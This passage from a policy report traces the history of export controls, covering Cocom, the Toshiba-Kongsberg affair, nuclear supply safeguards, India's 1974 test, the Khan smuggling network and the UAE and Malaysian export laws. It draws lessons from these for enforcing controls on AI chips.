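The neutral states agreed more readily to block re-exports of other countries' goods than to restrict exports of their own. Blocking a re-export cost them a middleman's margin, which was less than they lost by restricting their own industries, and refusing would have endangered their supply of American technology. Switzerland at first agreed only to keep its strategic exports from growing, and accepted tighter quotas after the United States blocked Swiss purchases. Sweden accepted controls on its own goods under similar pressure.

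Jensen-Eriksen concludes that none of the neutrals could resist American demands for cooperation, but his own account of the Finnish tankers suggests only that none could refuse to cooperate altogether. The neutrals supplied about half of non-communist countries' exports to communist Europe during the Korean War, and still supplied nearly 40 per cent in the late 1950s. Their share was high partly because other countries' trade had collapsed, but it shows that neutrals could cooperate over strategic goods and keep a large ordinary trade with the East.

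The Swiss and Finns had motives for cooperating besides fear of American retaliation. A British diplomat thought the Swiss "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians", and many owners of Finnish companies were strong anti-communists who wanted to show that they belonged to the West. Because threats and convictions both encouraged cooperation, we cannot tell from these cases how far either would have worked alone.

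Secrecy also helped, because the United States cared about the content of the policy and Sweden cared about its form, so an unofficial deal suited both. But each neutral state bargained with Washington on its own. Denmark, as a Cocom member, could join other small members in blocking American proposals, and it kept a fairly independent trade policy. Sweden, which stayed formally outside Cocom, conceded more in practice.

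### Licensing benefits for comparable controls

By the 1980s, several newly industrialised economies could make or pass on goods that Cocom controlled. Cocom members asked governments outside the group for five things: import certificates and delivery verification, controls on re-exports, controls on exports of their own products, help with checks before licensing and after shipment, and cooperation in enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

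Section 5(k) of the U.S. Export Administration Act rewarded countries that agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to Cocom's. The Commerce Department had to treat exports to such a country like exports to a Cocom member, according to the U.S. Code's *National security controls*. American companies could then ship many goods there without an individual licence, and the country's firms needed fewer American permissions to re-export goods.

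Officials divided this treatment into nine benefits and promised to grant them as a country made progress on the five requests. By the end of 1990, Switzerland and Finland had eight of the nine, and officials expected Austria to reach the same level soon. Sweden had three. Singapore had two, both since October 1987. One was obsolete and the other covered sales to government agencies, and the National Academies counted neither among the benefits of significant value. Singapore had evidently done enough to count as cooperating, but not enough to qualify for benefits its traders would have noticed.

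South Korea shared more of the American interest. It had no direct trade with the countries Cocom restricted, because it assumed goods sent there could reach North Korea. Even so, its parliament took until 1989 to ratify an understanding signed with the United States in 1987. In Hong Kong, then under British rule, the United States required import certificates but offered no 5(k) benefits.

The rewards were weak for two reasons. Most Cocom members hardly restricted sales of controlled goods to friendly countries, so they had no privileges to offer, and a government that declined to cooperate faced no real penalty. American licensing had also become so quick for most of these countries that an exemption saved little time. The easing of controls for the UAE in July 2026 is a similar reward, but it is worth more because the goods are much harder to obtain without it.

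### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of Cocom's rules took place in two member countries, Japan and Norway. In autumn 1979, the Soviet trade agency Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. The firm's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study from the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, reconstructs the deal from published sources.

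Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million. They could cut ship propellers while moving along nine axes at once, but Cocom's rules allowed only two. More axes allow more complicated and smoother blades, which make less noise under water. The Soviet buyers insisted on control units from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, which signed a separate contract for about $2 million in April 1981. Because the Japanese authorities were already watching Wako Koeki over its trade with Vietnam, the large trading house C. Itoh took over as exporter. C. Itoh seems not to have known of the deception, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

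Both manufacturers lied to their governments. Toshiba Machine described the equipment as a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electric power project in Leningrad, while Kongsberg declared its controller as the permitted version. According to Wicken, no country's customs service was equipped to open and test such goods. Officials checked the papers and otherwise relied on the companies to police themselves. The machines reached the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984, and staff from both companies travelled there to install them and train the operators. Toshiba Machine also sold the yard four smaller five-axis machines, which it called drilling machines, for $10.7 million. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, approved that sale as well.

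Some Toshiba employees later justified the sales by saying that companies in other countries were also breaking the rules. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, a law firm's inquiry for the Toshiba Corporation found that whistle-blowers had been silenced and records burned.

In the usual account, the sale came to light through a personal quarrel. Kumagai lost his job, allegedly tried to make Toshiba pay for his silence, and wrote to Cocom in December 1985 with what he knew. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) also reports a rival account, in which the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale. Both accounts may be true, but Japanese and Norwegian inspectors did not discover the sale in either one.

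The Japanese government was slow to accept the evidence. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an analyst's personal account in the agency's internal journal, gives the sequence:

- Early to mid-1986: The United States presents its first intelligence to Japan, which denies the allegations.
- December 1986: A senior Pentagon official returns with better evidence. Japan rejects it, relying on information from Toshiba.
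- January 1987: The United States presents the case at a Cocom meeting in Paris.
- February and March 1987: Norway begins a serious investigation. Japan denies involvement again.
- April 1987: After reports in the American press, Congress takes a closer interest and Japan opens an inquiry.
- May to July 1987: Japan admits the violation and revises its export procedures, while both houses of Congress vote for sanctions.

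Japan changed course after the publicity and the interest in Congress, which fits the view that governments respond to threats. But the American evidence had also improved since 1986, and Norway began to investigate before the story reached the press. The two governments may have differed in how much they wanted to know, or in how much they trusted the company.

MITI barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The ban cost the company an estimated $100 million or more in sales, compared with the roughly $28 million the two contracts had brought in. C. Itoh received a three-month ban on machine-tool exports to the same countries. The police arrested several employees, and senior executives resigned at both Toshiba Machine and its parent. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

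The Reagan administration wanted to limit the punishment and work with its allies on better controls. According to a government paper held by the CIA (1987), it let a Toshiba distribution licence lapse, audited the parent company's internal controls and tightened the conditions for defence contracts. Congress went further and wrote sanctions into the trade law of August 1988. Some members wanted to protect the Navy, and others were angry about the trade deficit with Japan. A foreign government trying to estimate the penalty for the next lapse would therefore have learned more about trade politics than about how the United States would treat a country with which it had no trade quarrel.

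The reforms addressed part of the problem. Until 1987, MITI could restrict exports only on economic grounds. Amendments that year let it also restrict them for international security, as the National Academies explain, and a new order specified the products and destinations. Norway passed a separate export control act in December 1987. These laws gave officials firmer powers and companies more to fear, but a customs officer still could not tell from the label whether a controller handled nine axes or two.

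Japan and Norway were American allies and members of Cocom, and Norway bordered the Soviet Union. Alignment with the United States did not prevent the breach, because both governments had left most of the checking to companies that profited from the sale. Alignment probably helped afterwards. Investigators in both countries could use domestic law against domestic firms, and neither government defended the trade once it had admitted the facts.

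### How much the controls delayed the Soviet Union

Historians agree more about who cooperated than about what the cooperation achieved. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who wrote the first full history of Cocom in 1968, thought the embargo had done little to hold back the Soviet economy or military. He had no access to confidential files and wrongly believed that Finland could not have cooperated, so he underestimated how many governments took part. He could still be right about the embargo's effect, because an embargo with wide support can achieve little if the target state can make the goods itself.

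In *Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno credits American leadership with holding Cocom together. He argues that allies complied best when Washington kept the lists to goods of clear military value and held its own exporters to the same rules. This fits the 1950s, when Cocom shortened its lists and the dispute with Finland faded. It is also a reason for caution about long lists today, although a shorter list that allies follow more closely may not deny the target state more.

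The submarine case shows how hard it is to measure the delay that export controls cause. The Soviet buyers paid millions of dollars and went along with an elaborate deception to get the machines, so they presumably could not make equally good ones soon enough. On one of the machines, visiting employees saw a twisted propeller of a kind suited to quiet submarines. But the machines began work only around the end of 1983, so they cannot explain the quietness of submarines built before then. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that it is little use for judging the controls, and parts of the Pentagon were using the affair to argue for more submarine funding.

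If the machines did matter, the controls had delayed the Soviet Navy until 1983, and the delay ended because the controls failed. The same evidence can therefore support both the claim that Cocom was valuable and the claim that it was porous. To choose between these claims, a historian would need to know what Soviet industry could have built without Western equipment, and when.

### Mechanisms without rates

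Case histories are good evidence of how export controls succeed or fail. Swedish officials tightened their rules after the United States held up supplies, while Austria's trade reform weakened its monitoring. Two sets of false papers got through customs in countries that had good reason to keep the machines from the Soviet Navy. Each of these could also happen under chip controls.

The same cases cannot show what share of controlled goods got through, because they include only the sales that were discovered. Historians write about Toshiba because Kumagai wrote a letter. If he had kept his job, the sale might have stayed in the records as two routine licences. More cases came to light because Norwegian police widened their inquiry in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that they found several other Western companies had been helping the Soviet Union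 acquire technology with military uses.

In early 1950, American officials reported no evidence that US strategic goods sent to Finland had been diverted. Finland may have enforced controls strictly, or its partners may have missed diversions. A lack of evidence is more reassuring when inspectors have looked hard for diversion.

### From the Soviet market to the Chinese one

Most of the enforcing states gave up little by cooperating with Cocom. Eastern trade mattered little to Switzerland's economy and hardly at all to Ireland's, and Norway sold a smaller share of its exports to Eastern Europe than most of Western Europe did. But China has for years been the largest trading partner of both Singapore and Malaysia. In terms of the enforcement condition set out earlier, these two states have much more trade and goodwill at stake. They also gain less from stopping diversion, because neither sees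 China the way Switzerland or Norway saw the Soviet Union.

American leverage has changed less. In the early 1950s, other countries accepted US re-export controls because many advanced products came only from the United States. By the 1980s, European and Japanese firms could supply much of the same technology, and the allies objected more to the controls. For the most advanced AI chips, the United States is again in a position like the one it held in the 1950s, and it will stay there as long as buyers have no good alternative to American suppliers.

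Finland is probably the closest precedent for Malaysia, since it had a large and profitable trade with the target state and still guarded Western goods against re-export. A government following the Finnish example would stop shipments of Nvidia servers at the port but keep renting out the servers in its own data centres, because that business, like the tankers, is domestic industry. The American licence requirement for remote access, in force since November 2026, also covers those rentals, and Washington never won an equivalent concession from Finland.

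## Case histories from nuclear supply

Cocom left each government to police its own companies. Suppliers of nuclear reactors and fuel went further and set conditions on how buyers could use the goods for as long as they lasted. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. A supplier therefore can't tell from the goods alone whether a purchase is peaceful or military.

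India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor it had promised to use peacefully. The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which came to light in 2003, resembles the chip trade more closely because much of its business ran through countries that were neither the source of the technology nor its destination.

### What a buyer of nuclear technology agrees to

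The United States exports reactors, their critical parts and their fuel only to countries with which it has a "123 agreement", named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The UAE has had one since 2009 and Singapore since 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025) lists nine conditions that an agreement must contain if the buyer has no nuclear weapons. Even with an agreement in place, each export needs its own licence or other authorisation.

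The most important condition involves the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The buyer must accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. They work much like an audit:

1. The government measures its uranium and plutonium, keeps accounts of them and reports changes to the IAEA.
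2. Inspectors count or weigh the material, take samples and compare the results with the accounts.
3. Between visits, seals and cameras record whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents.
4. If material is missing and the government cannot explain why, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors can check some of the other conditions only in part, and some not at all.

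| Condition | What a supplier relies on |
|---|---|
| No use for explosives or any other military purpose | The buyer's word, with inspection for explosive use only |
| IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material | Outside inspection |
| No transfer to another country without American consent | The buyer's word; inspectors would look for missing nuclear material, but not for every pump or drawing |
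| No enrichment, and no reprocessing (separating plutonium from spent fuel), without American approval | The buyer's word, with inspection of declared plants |
| Physical security for the material | Mostly the buyer's word |
| American right to demand the goods back | The buyer's willingness to hand them over |

The U.S. Code calls the peaceful-use condition "a guaranty by the cooperating party", and for some military uses that guaranty is all there is. IAEA safeguards are meant to detect material going into nuclear explosives. Inspectors are not responsible for finding out whether a reactor also supplies electricity to a naval base.

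Under the U.S. Code, the right of return applies if the buyer detonates a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. But American officials could not enter the buyer's country and remove a reactor without its consent, so the supplier's practical remedy is to stop sending fuel and parts.

Before approving reprocessing at a new plant, US officials must give the most weight to whether they would get "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the buyer could turn the material into a bomb. Safeguards are supposed to detect a diversion while other governments still have time to respond. They can't physically stop a government from taking plutonium already on its territory.

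The response to a violation is less certain than the list of conditions suggests. American law requires the United States to end nuclear exports to a country that materially breaks its agreement or helps a state without nuclear weapons to get them. The president can waive this requirement by determining that a cutoff would seriously harm non-proliferation policy or endanger national security, and the waiver stands unless Congress passes a resolution against it. In the enforcement condition set out earlier, inspections raise p, the chance of discovery, but the possibility of a waiver makes q, the chance of a penalty, depend on politics at the time.

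### India's reading of "peaceful"

In 1956 the United States agreed to provide heavy water for CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada was supplying to India. India promised to use the heavy water only to research and use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Its agreement with Canada included only minimal safeguards, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. This position was less unusual then than it would be now, since American and Soviet engineers were also studying nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and reach gas deposits.

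The suppliers had plenty of warning. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), citing declassified documents, reports that Canadian inspectors who visited the reactor in June 1968 found data suggesting India was moving towards a nuclear device. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not regard any explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned that a test would make Canada reassess its cooperation. Indira Gandhi, his Indian counterpart, dismissed this as "hypothetical", according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a group critical of the nuclear industry.

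India tested its device on 18 May 1974 and later admitted that the plutonium had come from CIRUS. It denied breaking its agreement with Canada, arguing that the explosive was peaceful and that the uranium used to produce the plutonium was not Canadian. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a telegram sent on the day of the test, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) observed that India did not accept Washington's interpretation of the heavy-water pledge either. He also reviewed Indian officials' public statements, which had mentioned only studying peaceful explosions, and found "no dissimulation" in them.

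Better inspections might not have prevented the test, because both suppliers already suspected what India was doing. They had not agreed with India on what "peaceful" excluded or set a definite penalty for violations. The dispute over whether BIS's 2023 rule covered rented chips is similar. If a condition has two plausible readings, a government or company with money at stake will usually choose the one that suits it.

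In 1986, India was still the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes, according to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986). India never had to give up the imported reactor, CIRUS, which ran until 2010.

### Tighter terms and a large exception

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India after India's nuclear test and ended it in May 1976, according to the campaigner David Martin. In December it announced a stricter export policy, which it sent to the IAEA to share with all members (IAEA's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977)). The policy required importing countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their whole nuclear programme. That month Canada also ended its cooperation with Pakistan, which had not tested a device and lost its supplier partly because of India's test.

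The exporters also began to coordinate, setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after the Indian test (O'Donnell and Edwards, 2024, *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*). Without common terms, a buyer that refused Canada's conditions could have gone to another supplier. Canada and the United States also threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that had not ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified it within about two years of the test.

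In 1978 Congress made comprehensive safeguards a condition of American supply and required exports to stop after a nuclear test or a breach of safeguards. Paul Leventhal, who ran the Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation group, credited CIRUS with both this law and the suppliers' later rule on comprehensive safeguards (Leventhal 2005, *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*). He advocated strict controls, but the content of the new rules supports his claim. Under the older approach, a supplier might safeguard one reactor and know nothing about the plant next door, whereas comprehensive safeguards required accounting for all of a country's declared nuclear material.

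The most demanding 123 agreement came much later, with the UAE in 2009. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing and accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access to sites and information. If it breaks the promise on enrichment, the United States can end cooperation and demand its goods back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (2010), an accompanying minute entitles the UAE to ask for better terms if Washington gives them to another state in the Middle East. The minute addresses the risk that a government accepting strict terms early will see its neighbours get easier ones.

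India eventually got an exception. In 2006 Congress cleared the way for a 123 agreement with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the United States concluded the agreement and persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make a similar exception, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. India also obtained consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, provided it built a new plant under IAEA safeguards. Canada signed its own agreement with India in 2010. Canada issues export licences only if India assures peaceful use of each shipment and sends the material to facilities under IAEA safeguards, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission.

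Pakistan has protested India's recent deal to buy Canadian uranium, reportedly worth about $2.6 billion. Its foreign ministry called the deal "yet another country-specific exception", according to The Express Tribune. The protest is self-interested but accurate. India did go without American and Canadian nuclear supply for about three decades, which was a real punishment, and the new terms are much tighter than those of 1956. But a country that expects to become as valuable to the United States as India did may also expect to outlast a cutoff.

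### The Khan network and the states it used

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that supplied Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, and they could not be recovered, just as a stolen copy of a model's weights could not be. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons.

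Pakistan could copy the drawings, but it still needed special metals, precision parts and electronics. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* records that many of these passed through Dubai, the UAE's trading centre. In 1985 Dubai opened the Jebel Ali Free Zone, where companies paid no import or export duties. That year, according to German customs documents, employees of the German firm Leybold-Heraeus made enrichment components that travelled to Dubai through Switzerland and France. French investigators believed the components were for Pakistan.

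The network then began to sell as well as buy. In 1987 Khan's associates reportedly met Iranian officials in Dubai and offered them drawings and up to 2,000 centrifuges. In 1994 and 1995 B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, allegedly arranged to ship two containers of centrifuge components through the port to Iran for $3 million.

Libya's order involved a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which made centrifuge parts and sent them in four shipments to Aryash Trading in Dubai in 2002 and 2003. American and British intelligence tracked five containers of these parts on the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya. In October 2003 the ship's German owner brought it into an Italian port, where authorities seized the containers. Neither Malaysian nor Emirati customs had stopped them. IAEA inspectors had no reason to visit the factory or the warehouse, because the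 shipments contained no nuclear material.

According to Tahir, the ship also carried an aluminium casting and a dynamo for Libya's centrifuge workshop. Two weeks after the seizure he arranged to send Libya an electrical cabinet and a voltage regulator, again through Dubai, so the interception had evidently not closed the route.

The consequences for the people involved depended heavily on where they were. The Netherlands reportedly jailed Hank Slebos, a Dutch supplier, for a year in 1985 after he tried to send a high-speed oscilloscope to a UAE company without a licence. In 2001 a British court convicted Abu Bakar Siddiqui, allegedly one of Khan's buyers, of illegally exporting strategic materials to Pakistan. Both countries had export control laws that these men had broken.

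Malaysia had no comparable law. Its police accepted SCOPE's explanation that it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The government then held Tahir without trial from 2004 to 2008 under an internal security law. In Pakistan, President Pervez Musharraf pardoned Khan after Khan confessed on television, and the authorities kept him under house arrest until 2009. Pakistan was protecting the architect of its own bomb, so more inspectors or better training would have made no difference there. In Malaysia and the UAE, though, an official who wanted to stop a suspicious shipment would have struggled to find a law that allowed it.

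### The threat of 2007

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Malaysia and the UAE now had an international duty to legislate, but neither did so quickly.

The United States made its most open threat in February 2007, when BIS's *Country Group C* (2007) invited comments on a new category of "destinations of diversion concern". BIS proposed to judge countries by how much cargo passed through them, how adequate their export controls were, whether they had shown they could not control diversion, and whether their governments were "unwilling or unable" to help the United States intercept shipments. Countries in the group might lose licence exemptions and face more end-use checks, slower approvals and more refusals.

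The notice treated unwillingness and inability as equivalent, although they call for different remedies. BIS could argue that a diverted part does the same harm either way. BIS also described the training and legal advice it was giving transit countries, so it was combining threats with assistance.

The document named no country, but the Congressional Research Service reports that observers widely took it to be aimed at the UAE. Six months later, on 31 August 2007, the UAE's president issued a federal law allowing the authorities to restrict imports, exports and re-exports on national security and other grounds (WAM's *UAE President Issues Law on Commodities Subject to Import and Export Control* (2007)). Export Law Blog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws* linked the law to U.S. pressure and noted that Iran denounced it almost at once.

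The threat in BIS's notice probably hastened the UAE's law, but the drafting had started well before it. *Successful US – UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop* (2007), a leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Abu Dhabi, reports that a legal adviser to the UAE's economy ministry told American officials at a workshop in September 2007 that the process had begun about three years earlier. He said a committee of some 20 public and private institutions had tried to balance security against trade, and he mentioned Resolution 1540 and American-sponsored workshops as influences. Emirati officials had some reason to present the law as their own idea, but the Americans could easily have checked the three-year history because they had run the workshops.

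The drafters based the strategic goods section on Singapore's law because they saw the UAE as a similar trading hub. They also copied Singapore's list of controlled goods, which Singapore was about to replace with one with over 1,000 more items. The American team urged them to adopt the European Union's list instead.

### Three years without regulations

UAE officials used the new law to stop cargo. In 2008 the UAE disrupted a trade in 240 kilograms of zirconium and impounded aluminium tubes from Malaysia and titanium sheets from China. In July 2009 it seized a North Korean military shipment bound for Iran. The Wisconsin Project's entries for the previous quarter of a century record no seizures by the UAE, although some may have gone unreported. The UAE's ambassador told the US Commerce Secretary that his country had shut down dozens of companies involved in moving controlled goods.

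The routine part of export control advanced much more slowly. In July 2009 another leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Abu Dhabi (2009) reported that the UAE had not drafted the regulations needed to implement the law and had no licensing authority. A planned office of about 20 people was still being set up. Additions to the control list needed approval from a cabinet-level committee that had begun meeting only that spring. A year later the regulations were still not in place.

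The UAE could plausibly claim that it lacked expertise. Its lawyers asked their American visitors basic questions about licensing and were startled by how many licences the United States issued each year. At one port, officials screened 1,000 consignments a day and picked five to ten for a closer look. A court dismissed a prosecution over zirconium after the judge noticed that the law controlled zirconium rods but the goods were pipes. The case was still under appeal in mid-2009.

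But the same government moved much faster when it wanted reactors. It published its nuclear energy policy in April 2008 and had a nuclear law and a regulator by October 2009. It hired William Travers, a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to run the regulator, and it could have recruited export licensing specialists too. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear regulator oversees a few sites, while an export control office has to work with customs services in seven emirates. Even so, a lack of skill doesn't seem enough to explain three years without regulations.

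Trade with Iran gave Dubai a reason to go slowly on export controls. This trade through Dubai's ports almost tripled between 1997 and 2001, to 12 billion dirhams, and more than 300 Iranian companies had operated in the Jebel Ali Free Zone by 2005. Officials could seize an occasional shipment, sometimes acting on American intelligence, without disturbing much of this business, but under a full licensing system they would have had to question many ordinary traders. When American officials suggested publicising prosecutions to deter others, the Emirati side worried about its relations with other countries.

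Washington could also offer the 123 agreement as a reward. Some members of Congress wanted to withhold nuclear cooperation until the president could certify that the UAE had strengthened its export controls and curbed illicit trade with Iran. Congress never made this a condition, and the agreement entered into force in December 2009 while the regulations were still unwritten. The United States had given up much of its leverage, although each nuclear export still needed approval.

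Congress restored some of that leverage in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service, a sanctions law barred nuclear exports to any country with a company that the United States had sanctioned for certain weapons-related dealings with Iran. The rule gave governments a direct interest in what their traders were doing, but they could lose nuclear imports because of companies they might know nothing about. The president can waive the rule or license exports to innocent companies case by case.

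Smuggling through the UAE continued. In 2013 an Iranian company and its two Dubai subsidiaries pleaded guilty in the United States to charges over exporting more than $30 million worth of computer equipment to Iran through Dubai. Nearly all the convictions in the Wisconsin Project's chronology were in American courts, and none was in a UAE court. The UAE issued a further law on sensitive goods in 2021 (*Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation*). Between February and July 2025 the US Treasury still sanctioned dozens of UAE-based companies, people and ships, according to Chambers' *Amid shifting geopolitical priorities, US sanctions continue to focus*. These counts don't measure how much got through, but they suggest that the UAE became much more willing to stop a particular shipment without becoming equally willing to punish the traders behind it.

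### Malaysia legislates before a summit

Malaysia took even longer to pass a law. It began drafting in 2005, according to *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*, a summary by the Malaysian business association MASSA. The non-proliferation researcher Stephanie Lieggi notes that the government announced the finished law only in April 2010, on the eve of a nuclear security summit in Washington. In *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, Malaysia's Ministry of International Trade and Industry attributes the law to Resolution 1540.

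The resolution explains why Malaysia needed a law, but not why it adopted one that week. Malaysia's government denied any connection with the summit, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010). According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*, the law spared Malaysia an embarrassment there. Nazri Abdul Aziz, a Malaysian minister, hoped the law would protect the country's exporters from exploitation, a reasonable concern after SCOPE.

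Prime Minister Najib Razak, who had taken office in 2009, was trying to improve relations with Washington. When he met President Obama during the summit, he also offered to send military medical staff to Afghanistan, and relations warmed markedly afterwards, according to CSIS's *From Strength to Empowerment*. The export law seems to have been part of this effort. Malaysia had little to fear from Libyan or Iranian centrifuges, so better relations with the United States were probably worth more to it than the law's direct security benefit.

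The UAE passed its law after a threat, while Malaysia passed its law before a friendly meeting. Officials in both countries had spent years on drafts that followed from Resolution 1540, and both laws passed when the United States was paying close attention. American influence therefore seems to explain the timing better than the original decision to legislate. It had some influence on that decision too, since Washington had promoted the resolution and helped the UAE with its drafting.

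Malaysia's Act allows the death penalty or life imprisonment for violations that lead to deaths, but neither these penalties nor the timing of the law shows how officers later used it. The Act did give Malaysia powers it could apply to other goods, and the country used them in 2025 to require permits for AI chips.

### From plutonium to chips

Chips would be easier for inspectors to account for than plutonium. Plutonium passes through pipes and sticks to equipment, so measurements never match the accounts exactly, and a dishonest operator can hide a theft in the difference. Chips are separate items that inspectors can count, and manufacturers can give each one its own serial number. If a data centre has declared 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 9,900, either the count is wrong or someone has to account for the other 100.

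But inspectors would learn less from a correct count of chips than from a correct count of plutonium, which shows that the plutonium in a sealed store is not in a bomb. A chip in its declared rack may still be working for a customer in China, so inspectors would also have to see customer and usage records.

Chip smuggling also gives others less time to react than plutonium diversion does. A government that diverts plutonium still has to build a weapon, while a smuggled server is useful as soon as someone plugs it in. But one server matters far less than one bomb's worth of plutonium, so an inspector who discovers a leak of chips after six months can still prevent most of the damage, provided that the leak would have continued.

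The right to demand return is somewhat more practical for chips than for reactors, because servers are much easier to ship. The host government or the company would still have to hand them over. Refusing further supply is the stronger threat in both trades. A reactor eventually stops without new fuel, but installed chips keep working until they fail or become obsolete.

The political setting is much less favourable to chip controls than to nuclear controls. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a Malaysian official who admits IAEA inspectors is carrying out Malaysia's own obligation, whereas admitting BIS inspectors means helping the United States enforce a policy against Malaysia's largest trading partner. The IAEA also has a permanent staff and answers to a board of member states. No such body exists for chips, and BIS needs the host's permission for each overseas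 check.

Nuclear suppliers also have few customers to watch. One company was to run all four of the UAE's first reactors at a single site, while advanced chips go to many companies that can resell them, rent them out or go bankrupt. Limiting sales to a short list of approved entities makes the chip trade more like nuclear supply and should make those entities easier to inspect. However, the Khan network worked in Dubai through companies like Aryash Trading, which had no reactor and no safeguards agreement. Chips could be diverted through small trading firms in the same way, even if nearby data centres are well inspected.

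## Comparisons across countries and before and after pressure

The UAE and Malaysia both passed export laws while the United States was paying close attention, but two countries are too few to show how governments usually behave. Comparing many countries, or one country before and after a change in pressure, can show more. The available figures mostly concern weapons technology and goods for Russia, so applying any comparison to AI chips first requires checking whether something else changed at the same time and whether the goods took another route.

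### Laws on paper

Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted less than three months after A. Q. Khan's televised confession, binds every UN member. Governments may not help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for such groups to try. They must also account for and guard the relevant materials, police their borders, and control exports, re-exports and transhipment (moving cargo from one ship or vehicle to another on its way to another country). A Security Council committee collects reports from governments and connects governments that need help with those that offer it.

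The committee cannot punish a government that does nothing, and no international body is responsible for testing whether national controls work. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear smuggling, tries to fill this gap with an index. The latest edition, *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), scores 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, using information from 2022 and 2023. A country can earn up to 1,300 points: 200 for legislation, 200 for the ability to monitor trade, 400 for enforcement, 400 for preventing illicit financing, and 100 for international commitments. Countries can also lose points for bad conduct, and North Korea's total score was −188.

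| Country | World rank | Total (of 1,300) | Legislation (of 200) | Monitoring (of 200) | Financing (of 400) | Enforcement (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 1,041 | 192 | 166 | 265 | 348 |
| UAE | 36 | 898 | 200 | 166 | 163 | 312 |
| Kazakhstan | 43 | 842 | 196 | 116 | 129 | 317 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 881 | 198 | 145 | 190 | 305 |
| Thailand | 55 | 776 | 180 | 153 | 152 | 233 |
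| Turkey | 60 | 738 | 188 | 150 | 117 | 188 |
| China | 94 | 578 | 197 | 162 | 105 | 58 |

Singapore, the UAE, Malaysia and Thailand all score above the world average of 579. The UAE has a perfect score for legislation, about 15 years after American diplomats complained that it had a law but no regulations. China scores almost as high for legislation, with 197 points, so a researcher who looked only at statutes would rate the two countries as nearly equal. But China scores 58 out of 400 for enforcement.

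A country's legislation score is also a poor measure of its controls on AI chips. Malaysia had 198 of the 200 points before it controlled AI chips at all. Its trade ministry brought them under the Strategic Trade Act on 14 July 2025, and a second directive on 12 August added controls on items usable in nuclear weapons or missiles (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025). The index, like Resolution 1540, covers controls on weapons technology. A government can meet all its duties under the resolution and still allow the export of servers to commercial data centres in China.

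The war in Ukraine offers a rough test of whether high scores go with low diversion. In June 2022, BIS named 18 places through which restricted goods commonly passed on their way to Russia or Belarus, including Singapore, the UAE, Turkey, Kazakhstan and China. Their average score, about 776, is well above the world average, which only China and Nicaragua fall below. Kazakhstan scores 317 for enforcement, slightly more than Sweden's 311.

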